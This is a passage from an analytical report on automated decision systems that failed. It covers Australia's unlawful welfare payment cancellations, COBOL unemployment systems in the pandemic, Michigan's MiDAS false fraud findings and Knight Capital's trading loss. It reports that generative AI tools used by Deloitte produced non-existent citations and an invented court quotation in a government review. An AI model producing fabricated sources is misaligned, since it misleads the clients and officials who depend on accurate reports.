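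Section 42AM of the Act covers people who miss a task and are then told to get back in touch, or "reconnect". If they do not reconnect within 28 days, their payment can be cancelled. The software counted the 28 days from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, its second pause, but another 45 people then lost their payments.

DEWR attributed this to errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review DEWR commissioned from the consulting firm, concluded that existing controls could not stop automated processing that conflicted with a new policy. As an urgent step, Deloitte recommended blocking the messages that DEWR's system sent to Services Australia's system to cancel payments.

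The pause still prevented the great majority of these cancellations. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement published by The Antipoverty Centre (2026), put the number at more than 80,000 in the year before the pause, or about 20,000 a quarter. But the 45 failures show that an order to halt works only as well as it is enforced. A firm that tells its staff to intercept an AI agent's payments, but leaves the agent with access to the payment system, should expect some payments to get through.

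### What Deloitte found in the code

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine whether the whole system was working as intended. The designers had built the software around a rules engine, which keeps the rules separate from the rest of the program so that staff can change them in one place. Programmers had often bypassed it and written changes directly into the code. By 2025 the code contained thousands of lines that were duplicated, contradictory or needlessly complex, the kind of decay Lehman's second law predicts.

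The framework had no dedicated maintenance budget, although Deloitte thought this explained only part of the damage. No document linked each rule in the code to the law or policy behind it, so when Parliament amended section 42AF(2), nobody could look up which parts of the software depended on it. Even with such a document, the agencies might not have checked it, because in 2021 both believed there were no affected parts to find.

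Apart from the cancellations under section 42AF(2), Deloitte examined three incidents that had harmed 1,326 people.

| Date given by DEWR | People affected | What went wrong | Origin, according to Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,165 | Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long | Flaws in the 2018 design |
| February 2024 | 73 | People stayed in the Penalty Zone after staff had removed a demerit | A mistake made while repairing the first two errors |
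| May 2024 | 88 | People entered the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them | A flaw in the 2018 design |

In the first and last incidents, the code followed its specification, but the designers had translated the policy badly. As in Colorado, such errors are not evidence of a lack of maintenance. The February 2024 incident shows the danger of repairing code that nobody fully understands.

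The Ombudsman attributes one of the two errors behind the July 2023 incident to policy changes made in December 2020, not to the original design. According to the Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff had found the other error in April 2020, more than three years before the department released a fix. Better detection would have achieved little here without someone responsible for acting on what the IT staff found.

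Deloitte argued that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. It calculated an error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for people processing data by hand. The comparison is weak because the calculation counts every case in every month, including people whom nobody was trying to penalise, but only the errors DEWR had detected. It also leaves out the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled. The error rate among cancellations under section 42AF(2) was 100% for 27 months, because officials did not make the required choice in any of those cases.

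### How far to trust the Deloitte review

In August 2025 an academic told a journalist that Deloitte's full report cited works that did not exist. Letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte had used generative AI, without telling the department, to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. They also show that Deloitte accepted that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The errors included a faulty summary of Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt. Fortune (2025) reported that the original report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

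Deloitte reissued both the report and the shorter Statement of Assurance on 26 September 2025. The firm also refunded the final instalment of its fee, about A$98,000, according to Compliance Week's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance*. Deloitte's chief executive admitted in a letter of apology that the firm had not followed its review processes (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) records further corrections to the full report in February 2026.

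Deloitte insisted that its findings were unaffected. The false citations are a reason to look for other support for those findings, though they do not show that its analysis of the code was wrong. Deloitte had also used an AI tool in the technical part of the review, with DEWR's agreement. Deloitte had limited access to the older code, could not check live data, and did not conduct a formal audit.

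Several of its main findings have support elsewhere. The Ombudsman independently established that the software cancelled payments and left no room for a choice, and he could not confirm that the agencies' tests compared the code with the law. DEWR supplied the numbers of people affected by the three incidents and the failed pause, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. It also conceded that its checks were fragmented between its legal, policy and operational staff. The findings about the missing maintenance budget, the hard-coded fixes and the tangled code rest on Deloitte's interviews and technical work. The Ombudsman repeated Deloitte's conclusion that the system had become unstable, but he did not examine the code himself.

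### Compensation and the missing safeguards

DEWR began contacting the 964 people in June 2025, 11 months after it had paused the cancellations. By 1 December, 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. People with further losses, for example because they had to borrow money, needed to make a separate claim.

In a second report, the Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR argued that the compensation scheme required it to establish what each person had actually lost. The Ombudsman replied that each of them had lost a payment unlawfully, whatever a lawful process might have decided, and that the agencies should not make them search for old records to correct an official error. People had faced a similar demand for old payslips under Robodebt. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation,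 and the letter approving compensation did not give the amount.

The second report also questioned whether restoring human judgement would be enough. Services Australia officers often had only brief, generic notes from providers about a person's circumstances. In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of their findings that someone could not meet the requirements resulted from newly disclosed information. An officer who does not know that a person is homeless, for instance, cannot judge well whether to spare them a penalty. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, which included better record-keeping by providers. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million to fix the framework, most of it for human decision-makers.

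The 2022 Act that created the rule gap also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The Act set no deadline. DEWR worked on a draft through 2022 and 2023, then put it aside after the Robodebt report to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have issued the rules and amended them later if necessary.

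The safeguard might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations, although the Ombudsman believed it could have reduced the risk. DEWR described its draft as putting existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the fault. A version that required staff to check the code against the statute might have worked better.

### The partial restart

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), DEWR's secretary promised that the paused powers would return only when the decision processes and the software complied with the law. The restart planned for 26 October 2026 went ahead but covered only two powers. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* confirms that officials can again cancel payments when people fail to reconnect within four weeks, and suspend the payments of people who refuse work. DEWR had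 consulted the public on the Digital Protections Framework in September, but it was still a draft then, four and a half years after the Act required it.

Five advocacy groups that advise DEWR on the framework opposed the restart. They complained in a joint statement that the department had not answered their questions about whether the system was now lawful. They also pointed out that automatic suspensions, a far more common penalty than cancellation, had continued throughout the pauses. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimated that about 310,000 people had had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman knew of concerns about cancellations under the reconnection rule, but he focused his investigation on the 964 people. DEWR began inviting other people to claim compensation in October 2026.

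The power to cancel payments for persistent failures, which produced the 964 cases, is still paused. DEWR expects to restore it and the other remaining powers in early 2027. According to Shepparton News, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the work needed an extended period because these parts of the framework were more complex to make lawful.

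## COBOL benefit systems and what happened when they were replaced

American unemployment insurance allows a rough comparison of how old and new software perform, which Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework do not because each was a single system. Each state runs its own program, which pays people part of their former wages for a limited time after they lose a job. By 2020, 22 states had replaced the decades-old software behind these payments and 28 had not, and the pandemic then hit all of them in the same month.

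The old systems ran on COBOL (Common Business Oriented Language), a programming language from 1959. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), a study of what these systems cost the economy, reports that every state once used COBOL for unemployment benefits. Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, points out that the language can do the same tasks as any modern one. But the programs have become tangled over decades, as Lehman's second law would predict, so it is hard to change them and to find people who can. Several states looked for COBOL programmers in early 2020, and some programmers came out of retirement to help, but there were still too few.

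Some states kept COBOL because they lacked the money to replace it, and others because they struggled to run an old system alongside its successor. Federal help has been unreliable. After the pandemic the government offered up to $600 million in grants for new technology, but Congress cut this to $200 million in 2023. The Century Foundation, a think tank, describes a further clawback in *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite*.

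### More claims and new rules at the same time

Before 2020, Americans had never filed more than 695,000 new unemployment claims in a week. In the first week of April 2020 they filed more than 6 million. That spring, the CARES Act also let self-employed and gig workers claim for the first time, extended benefits by up to 13 weeks, and added $600 a week to every recipient's payment.

Policymakers chose a flat $600 because reprogramming the old state systems would have taken too long. An adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that they would have preferred to raise the percentage of former wages that benefits replace. Because the sum was flat, most recipients got more from benefits than they had earned at work. Lawmakers here limited the law to what the code could handle, unlike in Australia's penalty system, where nobody updated the code after Parliament changed the law.

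Wisconsin's COBOL benefit system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had maintained and extended for 50 years. When the software rejected a claim, a special unit had to process it by hand. The unit received between 50,000 and 100,000 of these claims a year before the pandemic and more than 250,000 in 2020. Each one also took longer because new federal programs had made the rules more complicated. The state enlarged the unit from 16 people to 140, and in June it was still processing claims from March.

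Unemployment applicants in Wisconsin could send supporting documents only by mail or fax, and staff typed them into the mainframe, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Wisconsin unemployment system will get yearly checkups after overhaul*. When Amy Pechacek took over the department in September 2020, she faced a backlog of 770,000 claims. StateScoop reported that the state cleared it with help from Google's machine-learning tools while the old mainframe was still running. Pechacek blamed staffing, training and the state's complex eligibility rules as well as the technology, according to the head of a Wisconsin technology association in *A perfect storm in Wisconsin jobless claims prompted tech overhaul* (Still).

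### Comparing the two groups of states

Navarrete used consumer spending to test whether states like Wisconsin did worse than states with newer systems. People waiting for a benefit buy less, and the businesses they would have bought from lose income too. The data cover about 10% of US credit and debit card spending and show each state's daily spending relative to its level in January 2020.

The method is called a two-way fixed-effects estimator. In simplified form, it assumes that

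spending in a state on a given day = state effect + day effect + β × (1 for a COBOL state from 13 March 2020, otherwise 0) + other factors + chance

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the day effect accounts for anything that affects every state on the same day, such as a national shock. β is the extra change in the COBOL states after 13 March, when the federal government declared an emergency. If spending had been level in both groups before that date and then fell by 10% in COBOL states and 7.2% elsewhere, β would be −2.8 percentage points.

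That is a fair measure of the harm only if spending in the two groups would have moved in parallel had their systems been equally good. There is clear reason to doubt this, because the states that still had COBOL leaned Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus and spent more time at home. In card data, someone who avoids restaurants for fear of infection looks much like someone who can't afford them because a benefit is late. Navarrete therefore adjusted for each state's Republican vote share in 2016, as a rough measure of both caution and state policy.

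| Version of the estimate | Extra fall in spending in COBOL states, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.1 |
| Adjusted for Republican vote share (the main estimate) | 2.8 |
| Also for Covid cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Also for five other state characteristics, such as poverty and education | 2.6 |
| Also for the unemployment rate | 2.4 |
| Adjusted for a Republican governor instead of vote share | 3.0 |
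| Governor plus all the other adjustments except vote share | 2.0 |
| Each COBOL state matched to similar states with newer systems | 3.7 to 4.8 |

Adjusting for vote share removes about a third of the raw difference, so the result depends heavily on how well vote share measures caution. The matching method gave the largest estimates, but the states it matched to the COBOL states were still far more likely to have a Republican governor. Those estimates may therefore also include some of the effect of caution.

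The main estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 5.4 points. As another check, Navarrete picked 28 states at random, treated them as the COBOL states, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real result was statistically distinguishable from the random ones at the 10% level, but not at the usual 5% level.

The pattern by income only partly fits the theory. Navarrete found no clear effect in the richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to lose their jobs, and the strongest effects in the two middle quarters. But the poorest quarter also showed no clear effect, though late benefits should have hurt them most. Navarrete suggests that the data for this group were noisier, or that people who needed the money for rent and food kept pursuing their claims.

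Other federal aid does not seem to explain the difference in spending, since COBOL states and other states received similar amounts per person in small-business loans, stimulus payments and food assistance. A companion chapter in Navarrete's dissertation, *Essays on the Macroeconomic and Measurement Consequences of Government Systems* (2024), written with three co-authors, found that COBOL states had 6.6% fewer new-business applications per person from March to July 2020. This finding adds only limited support because it relies on the same division of states and much the same method.

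### Late payments and the $40 billion estimate

Late payments are a more direct measure of how the software performed. After the pandemic began, the share of claims paid more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere. The difference grew to about 4 points when Navarrete added more adjustments. The data start when a person successfully files a claim, so they omit the hours or weeks spent trying to get through. But the margin of error may be too small, because the calculation treats a state's results in successive months as unrelated.

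COBOL accounts for a small part of the delay in paying claims. Between June and December 2020, the average state paid about 19% of claims more than 70 days late, compared with about 1% before the pandemic. States with newer systems also paid more than 15% of claims that late in every month from July to December. Newer software did not prevent long delays, though it may have made them somewhat less common.

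Navarrete estimates that the old systems cost at least $40 billion in lost economic output. He multiplied the 2.8% by spending on the kinds of purchases people usually make by card, in the 28 states, over the 121 days when the $600 supplement was in force. He calls the total conservative because it leaves out housing, health care and cars, and any losses after July. But the estimate is statistically uncertain, and across the confidence interval the same calculation gives a cost between about $3 billion and almost $80 billion.

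The estimate has also shrunk from draft to draft. An early version, whose abstract Slashdot reproduced, gave a 4.4-point fall in spending and a cost of $181 billion in 2012 dollars. That is close to the current version's result without the political adjustment. The 2024 draft of *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* gave the same 2.8-point fall as the current version, but a cost of $105 billion in 2019 dollars. Most of the later drop to $40 billion seems to come from counting fewer days. The current figure would be about $97 billion if it covered 13 March to the end of 2020.

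States that still used COBOL were also likely to have a clumsier website, no mobile version and an ageing mainframe, and Navarrete does not claim to separate the effect of COBOL from the effects of these other problems. The result is therefore about old benefit systems in general, and is not evidence that rewriting the same program in a newer language would have helped.

### No slower before the pandemic

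In normal times, COBOL states paid benefits at least as promptly as other states. Between January 2019 and February 2020, a slightly smaller share of their claims was more than 70 days late, and the share stayed below 2.5% every month in both groups. Officials comparing states' late payments in 2019 would have found no reason to replace COBOL.

That ranking would have measured how well the systems handled familiar claims under familiar rules, but not how long it would take to add new rules or how many claims would need manual processing when volume rose. According to Navarrete, the problems were already apparent after the recession that began in 2008, but good monthly figures in the years between made it easy to put off the expense of fixing them.

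The study cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of the extra claims, because both arrived within weeks of each other. In Wisconsin, they made each other worse. The special unit's staff grew almost ninefold, while rejected claims grew by a factor of 2.5 to 5. More complicated claims would explain why the state needed so many extra people.

AI agents can have the same hidden weakness. Suppose a shop's agent has handled refunds correctly for a year. This is good evidence that it can apply the current policy to the usual number of requests, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a product recall, when requests rise twentyfold and the shop changes its refund rules. To find out, the shop could test a copy of the agent under both changes at once and count how many requests it passes to a human.

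### Michigan's new system and its false accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its computer system in October 2013 with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The old system was 30 years old, according to an article quoted in ArnoldIT's *Rounding Error* (2020). Michigan wanted faster payments, but it also had financial reasons for the change. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). One of the agency's contractors recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud.

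*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay.

The software then sent the person a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, the agency found them guilty of intentional fraud. It also found them guilty if they ticked "I needed the money" as their reason, even if they had denied giving false information.

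Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it often contacted people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. Emails told them to check their online accounts but did not mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the system kept sending letters to the same address.

For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, on top of repayment and interest at 1% a month. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. If people neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Appealing on time did not always prevent this. Grant Bauserman promptly protested a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). Three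 months later, the agency agreed that he had been entitled to his benefits.

Robodebt began in July 2015, a month before Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings. Both systems treated a missing reply as proof of a debt, but Michigan's system was harsher in one respect because it also took this as proof of intent to defraud.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, from an early state review that overturned 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) describes a fuller review later that year, whose results were more complicated.

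| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer started the case, then an investigator took over | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the two rows give an error rate of about 70%. The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed. All the fraud allegations from this period involved 49,910 people, and Carr puts the number of wrongly accused at about 40,000. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the money, but they did not owe a penalty of up to four times the amount. In other cases, there had been no overpayment because the person had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed benefits for.

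Reviewers later reversed nearly half of the findings that an investigator had worked on, a smaller share than for other findings. This suggests that human review helped, though the cases that reached investigators may have been stronger to begin with. Staff who decided cases used the same decision trees as the software, so they were in much the same position as the Robodebt officers who checked debts under a rule that allowed averaging.

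The extent of automation is harder to establish than newspaper accounts suggest. The people suing the state dropped their claim that humans had reviewed hardly any cases and argued instead that the review was cursory. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of findings might have been fully automatic, which is hard to reconcile with its later count of 40,195 cases. The court noted that the parties used the term "auto-adjudication" inconsistently, which may explain part of the gap.

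### Ten years to a settlement

Lawyers sued state officials over MiDAS in April 2015, and the agency turned off the automatic fraud findings that August. In November the US Department of Labor concluded that the agency's practices had broken federal law. Among other things, the agency had inferred intent without staff assessing it, and had calculated some debts by assuming that wages were spread evenly over time. The state's 2017 review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

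Compensation for other losses took much longer. Some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional rights. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS went live, a judge gave final approval to the settlement for about 3,200 people, Bridge Michigan reported. That averages $6,250 each, before any legal fees.

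A separate federal case achieved less. The judge accepted that many people had legitimate grievances but refused to let them sue as a class because the system had treated them in different ways. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors, finding that the procedures had not violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). If an AI agent handles each case differently, the people it harms may also find it harder to show that they share one complaint.

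MiDAS was newly installed and its rules were faulty from the start, as in Colorado, so its failure was not a case of neglect. The state had changed its software and its approach to fraud at the same time. COBOL had not caused the problem the new approach was meant to solve, and a COBOL program could have applied the same harsh rules.

### Florida's newer system in 2020

Florida had also replaced its COBOL system, so Navarrete counts it among the 22 states with newer ones. The new system, CONNECT, cost $77 million, $14 million more than the original estimate. It performed badly during the pandemic, and Governor Ron DeSantis asked for an investigation.

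The state's inspector general found that the contract required CONNECT to handle at least 200,000 outside users at once. CBS News reported that the records showed tests with only about 4,200, and there was no evidence that the department had enforced the requirement. The contractor, Deloitte, replied that it had met the contract because 200,000 "concurrent" users does not mean 200,000 people doing something at the same moment (ABC Action News, *State report breaks down Florida's unemployment system's failings during the pandemic*). Whichever reading is right, the state could learn little from tests with 4,200 users about how the system would cope with a sudden wave of claims.

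Florida's state auditors had warned about other faults in CONNECT. They made 31 findings in 2015, and more than half were unresolved in 2019. By then the department had a list of over 600 open technical issues, according to the Miami Herald, but no process for determining how often each one occurred or how many people it affected. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, IT staff also found an error more than three years before the department there released a fix.

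Florida's new system was arguably less well maintained than Wisconsin's 50-year-old one. This limits what Navarrete's study can show about unmaintained systems, because it sorts states by the age of their technology, not by how well they maintained it. Florida counts as "modern", so its failures probably reduce the measured benefit of new systems. Sorting states by the number of faults they left unfixed might show a larger difference.

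### What a replacement has to get right

Replacing the remaining COBOL systems would be cheap if it worked. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 worth up to $16.5 million, and Navarrete calculates that all 28 states could modernise at that price for less than $500 million. This is probably too low. Michigan signed a contract with Deloitte in 2023 to replace MiDAS itself, by then "decade-old technology", at an estimated $78 million over ten years (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). At that price, 28 states would pay about $2.2 billion, which is still a small fraction of $40 billion.

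The harder part is getting a system that works better than the old one. Bridge Michigan reported that Michigan chose a product 15 states already used. Florida was one of them, so wide use is not much reassurance that the product works well. Navarrete also cites research showing that modernisation alone does not necessarily fix the problems. He suggests that states might start with cheaper repairs, such as letting people reset a password easily or file a whole claim on a phone. Wisconsin's department now plans to review its technology every year to avoid replacing everything once every 50 years.

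AI tools that translate COBOL into newer languages could make replacement cheaper and make up for the shortage of programmers, but a faithful translation keeps every mistake in the original. If the old program applies an income limit that the legislature has since abolished, the new one will too, and a test comparing their results will find no difference. Someone still has to compare the program's rules with the law, which is slow with 8.6 million lines of code. Both Australian agencies missed this step in 2022.

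Comparing the old and new programs is still worthwhile because it exposes changes that nobody has examined. Had Michigan run MiDAS beside its old system for a few months without sending any notices, staff could have read a sample of the new fraud findings before anyone lost a tax refund. A company moving an AI agent to a new model could likewise run both versions on last month's refund requests. It would need to closely check the cases where the results differ, and some where they match, since both versions may be applying an outdated policy.

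## Knight Capital and the rules for trading algorithms

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades made over about 45 minutes, because its software ran a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The industry already had rules on automated trading, and regulators have since examined how well firms follow such rules.

The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case, agreeing to the penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and no hearing tested them. The SEC wrote the order to show that Knight had broken a particular rule, so it focuses on the safeguards Knight lacked and does not compare Knight with other brokers. The dates, trade counts and sequence of events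 are more reliable than the SEC's opinions about what would have prevented the loss.

### A function that Knight dropped but did not delete

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, sent customers' orders to exchanges and other markets. It often split an order (the parent) into several smaller ones (the children), depending on how many shares were available on each market.

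Power Peg was an old function of SMARS that sent out child orders. A counter added up the shares traded so far, and the function stopped when the parent order was full. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, the buying would end after ten trades. Without a working counter, the router would keep buying 100 shares at a time for as long as it ran.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for another purpose, and it no longer worked for Power Peg. They did not retest Power Peg, and because it was not in use, nobody noticed that it could no longer stop.

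In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS and used a flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order, to switch it on. The same flag had once switched on Power Peg. The programmers meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" could only start the new function.

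Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, where "yes" still activated Power Peg. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so for SMARS, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code.

The accident therefore came out of the update that was supposed to remove the dormant code. Power Peg had sat on the servers for nine years, seven of them with a disabled counter, without doing any damage that the SEC reported. Knight no longer maintained Power Peg but was still changing the router around it, and that work triggered the old code. This differs from a program decaying because everyone has forgotten it. The people still changing a system are the most likely to trigger its dormant code, so they need to know it is there.

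### The warnings before 9:30

Some of the orders Knight received that morning were for trading before the market opened. An internal system began sending staff automatic emails about them at 8:01 and had sent 97 by the opening at 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. The staff who received them generally did not read them, and nobody was responsible for acting on them. The emails named the faulty function almost an hour and a half before it did any damage, so a reader who recognised the name of a function the firm had abandoned in 2003 might have prevented the loss. Knight did not use the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

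### 212 orders and 4 million trades

When the market opened, seven of the servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information did not reach SMARS.

In all, the defective code processed 212 customer orders. It turned them into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

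- 4,000,000 trades ÷ 212 orders ≈ 19,000 trades per order
- 4,000,000 trades ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,500 trades a second
- $460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million lost a minute

The SEC (2013) wrote in its press release that the router had sent more than 4 million orders. In the more careful settled order, 4 million is the number of executions, which are completed trades, and the number of orders is given only as "millions".

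The trades covered 397 million shares, about 100 per trade. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight did more than half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers as well.

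Undoing the update was a reasonable first response to a failure that began just after it, but this made things worse because the old version was dangerous in combination with the new orders. Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whatever the cause, and the SEC concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to do it. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of diagnosis cost about $100 million. But disconnecting a router that carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares would also have had drawbacks, and a technician without written authority might hesitate to do it. Knight had no time for the months of legal advice that preceded the pause in Australia's penalty system, so before the market opened it needed to have decided when technicians should disconnect the router.

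### Why the position limits stopped nothing

The unwanted shares collected in what Knight called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. It had a limit of $2 million, but Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much.

Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The firm's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place and relied on a person to watch it. It gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

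Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the opening, but they could not quickly work out where it came from because the account mixed positions from several sources. The router was making 1,500 trades a second, too fast for Knight's staff to check its decisions as it made them, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Other safeguards were in the wrong place. Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached SMARS, but the 212 customer orders were valid when they arrived. The errors arose inside the router, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with those that had gone in. Knight also limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price. This limit would not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had.

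One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build a limit that worked.

A rough calculation shows how much such a limit on SMARS might have saved. If the unwanted position grew steadily, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit in the first second. A firm-wide limit would have been much higher, because Knight traded on such a large scale. If it had been $200 million, SMARS would have reached it after about 80 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $14 million, assuming the loss stayed in proportion to the position. The assumptions of steady growth and proportional loss are crude, but the saving is so large that they hardly matter. The limit would also have worked even if nobody understood Power Peg.

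The SEC also named simpler precautions that could have helped, such as having a second technician check the installation, having somebody monitor the emails, or retesting Power Peg in 2005. Each would have caught one particular mistake. A limit linked to the router would have allowed some loss, but it would also have limited the damage from faults that nobody had thought of.

### Knight had already certified its controls

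The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. Knight had to comply with parts of it from 14 July 2011 and the rest from 30 November, so the whole rule had been in force for eight months when SMARS failed.

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the first deadline and decided they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, and later reviews did not address whether unused code on the servers needed a control. Australia's tests of its penalty software had a similar weakness.

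The later reviews also relied on poor documentation. Knight's written description of its controls initially left out a major trading group. It did not include another desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when the same desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after real trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. The repair was reasonable for that fault, but the next one occurred in a different system.

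In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting mistake, the certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Better wording would have changed little, because the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance, and the eight senior employees who had vouched for the controls believed that Knight complied. Senior certification gives someone a reason to ask questions, but it is reliable only if the review it is based on is sound.

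Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, about as much as it had lost every 70 seconds during the incident. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, so no broker had yet been penalized under the rule when Knight was deciding how much effort to put into complying with it.

### What trading rules require

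The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) gives the market access rule as it stood before the accident. It requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, though it can hand some regulatory checks to another registered broker.

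The rule does not mention software testing, unused code or a means of halting a system. The SEC faulted Knight on all of these under a general duty to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. Such general wording can cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee. But a firm may not realise what the duty includes until a regulator tells it, and the SEC told Knight only after the loss.

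Regulation SCI ("Systems Compliance and Integrity") is a separate set of SEC rules on the reliability of computer systems. It mainly covers exchanges, clearing agencies and other market infrastructure, and requires them to test and regularly review their systems. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to a broader range of important market participants, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others (SEC, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025). The lawyers Mikkelson and Occhipinto saw the withdrawals as part of a dramatic move away from regulation under a new SEC chair (*SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*, 2025). The SEC explained only that it no longer intended to issue final rules, so the decision is not evidence that the existing regulation works badly.

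The EU rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supervisors call RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use trading algorithms. The UK has kept a version of it since leaving the EU. The table compares RTS 6 with the American rule.

| Safeguard | US market access rule | EU rules | Knight in August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
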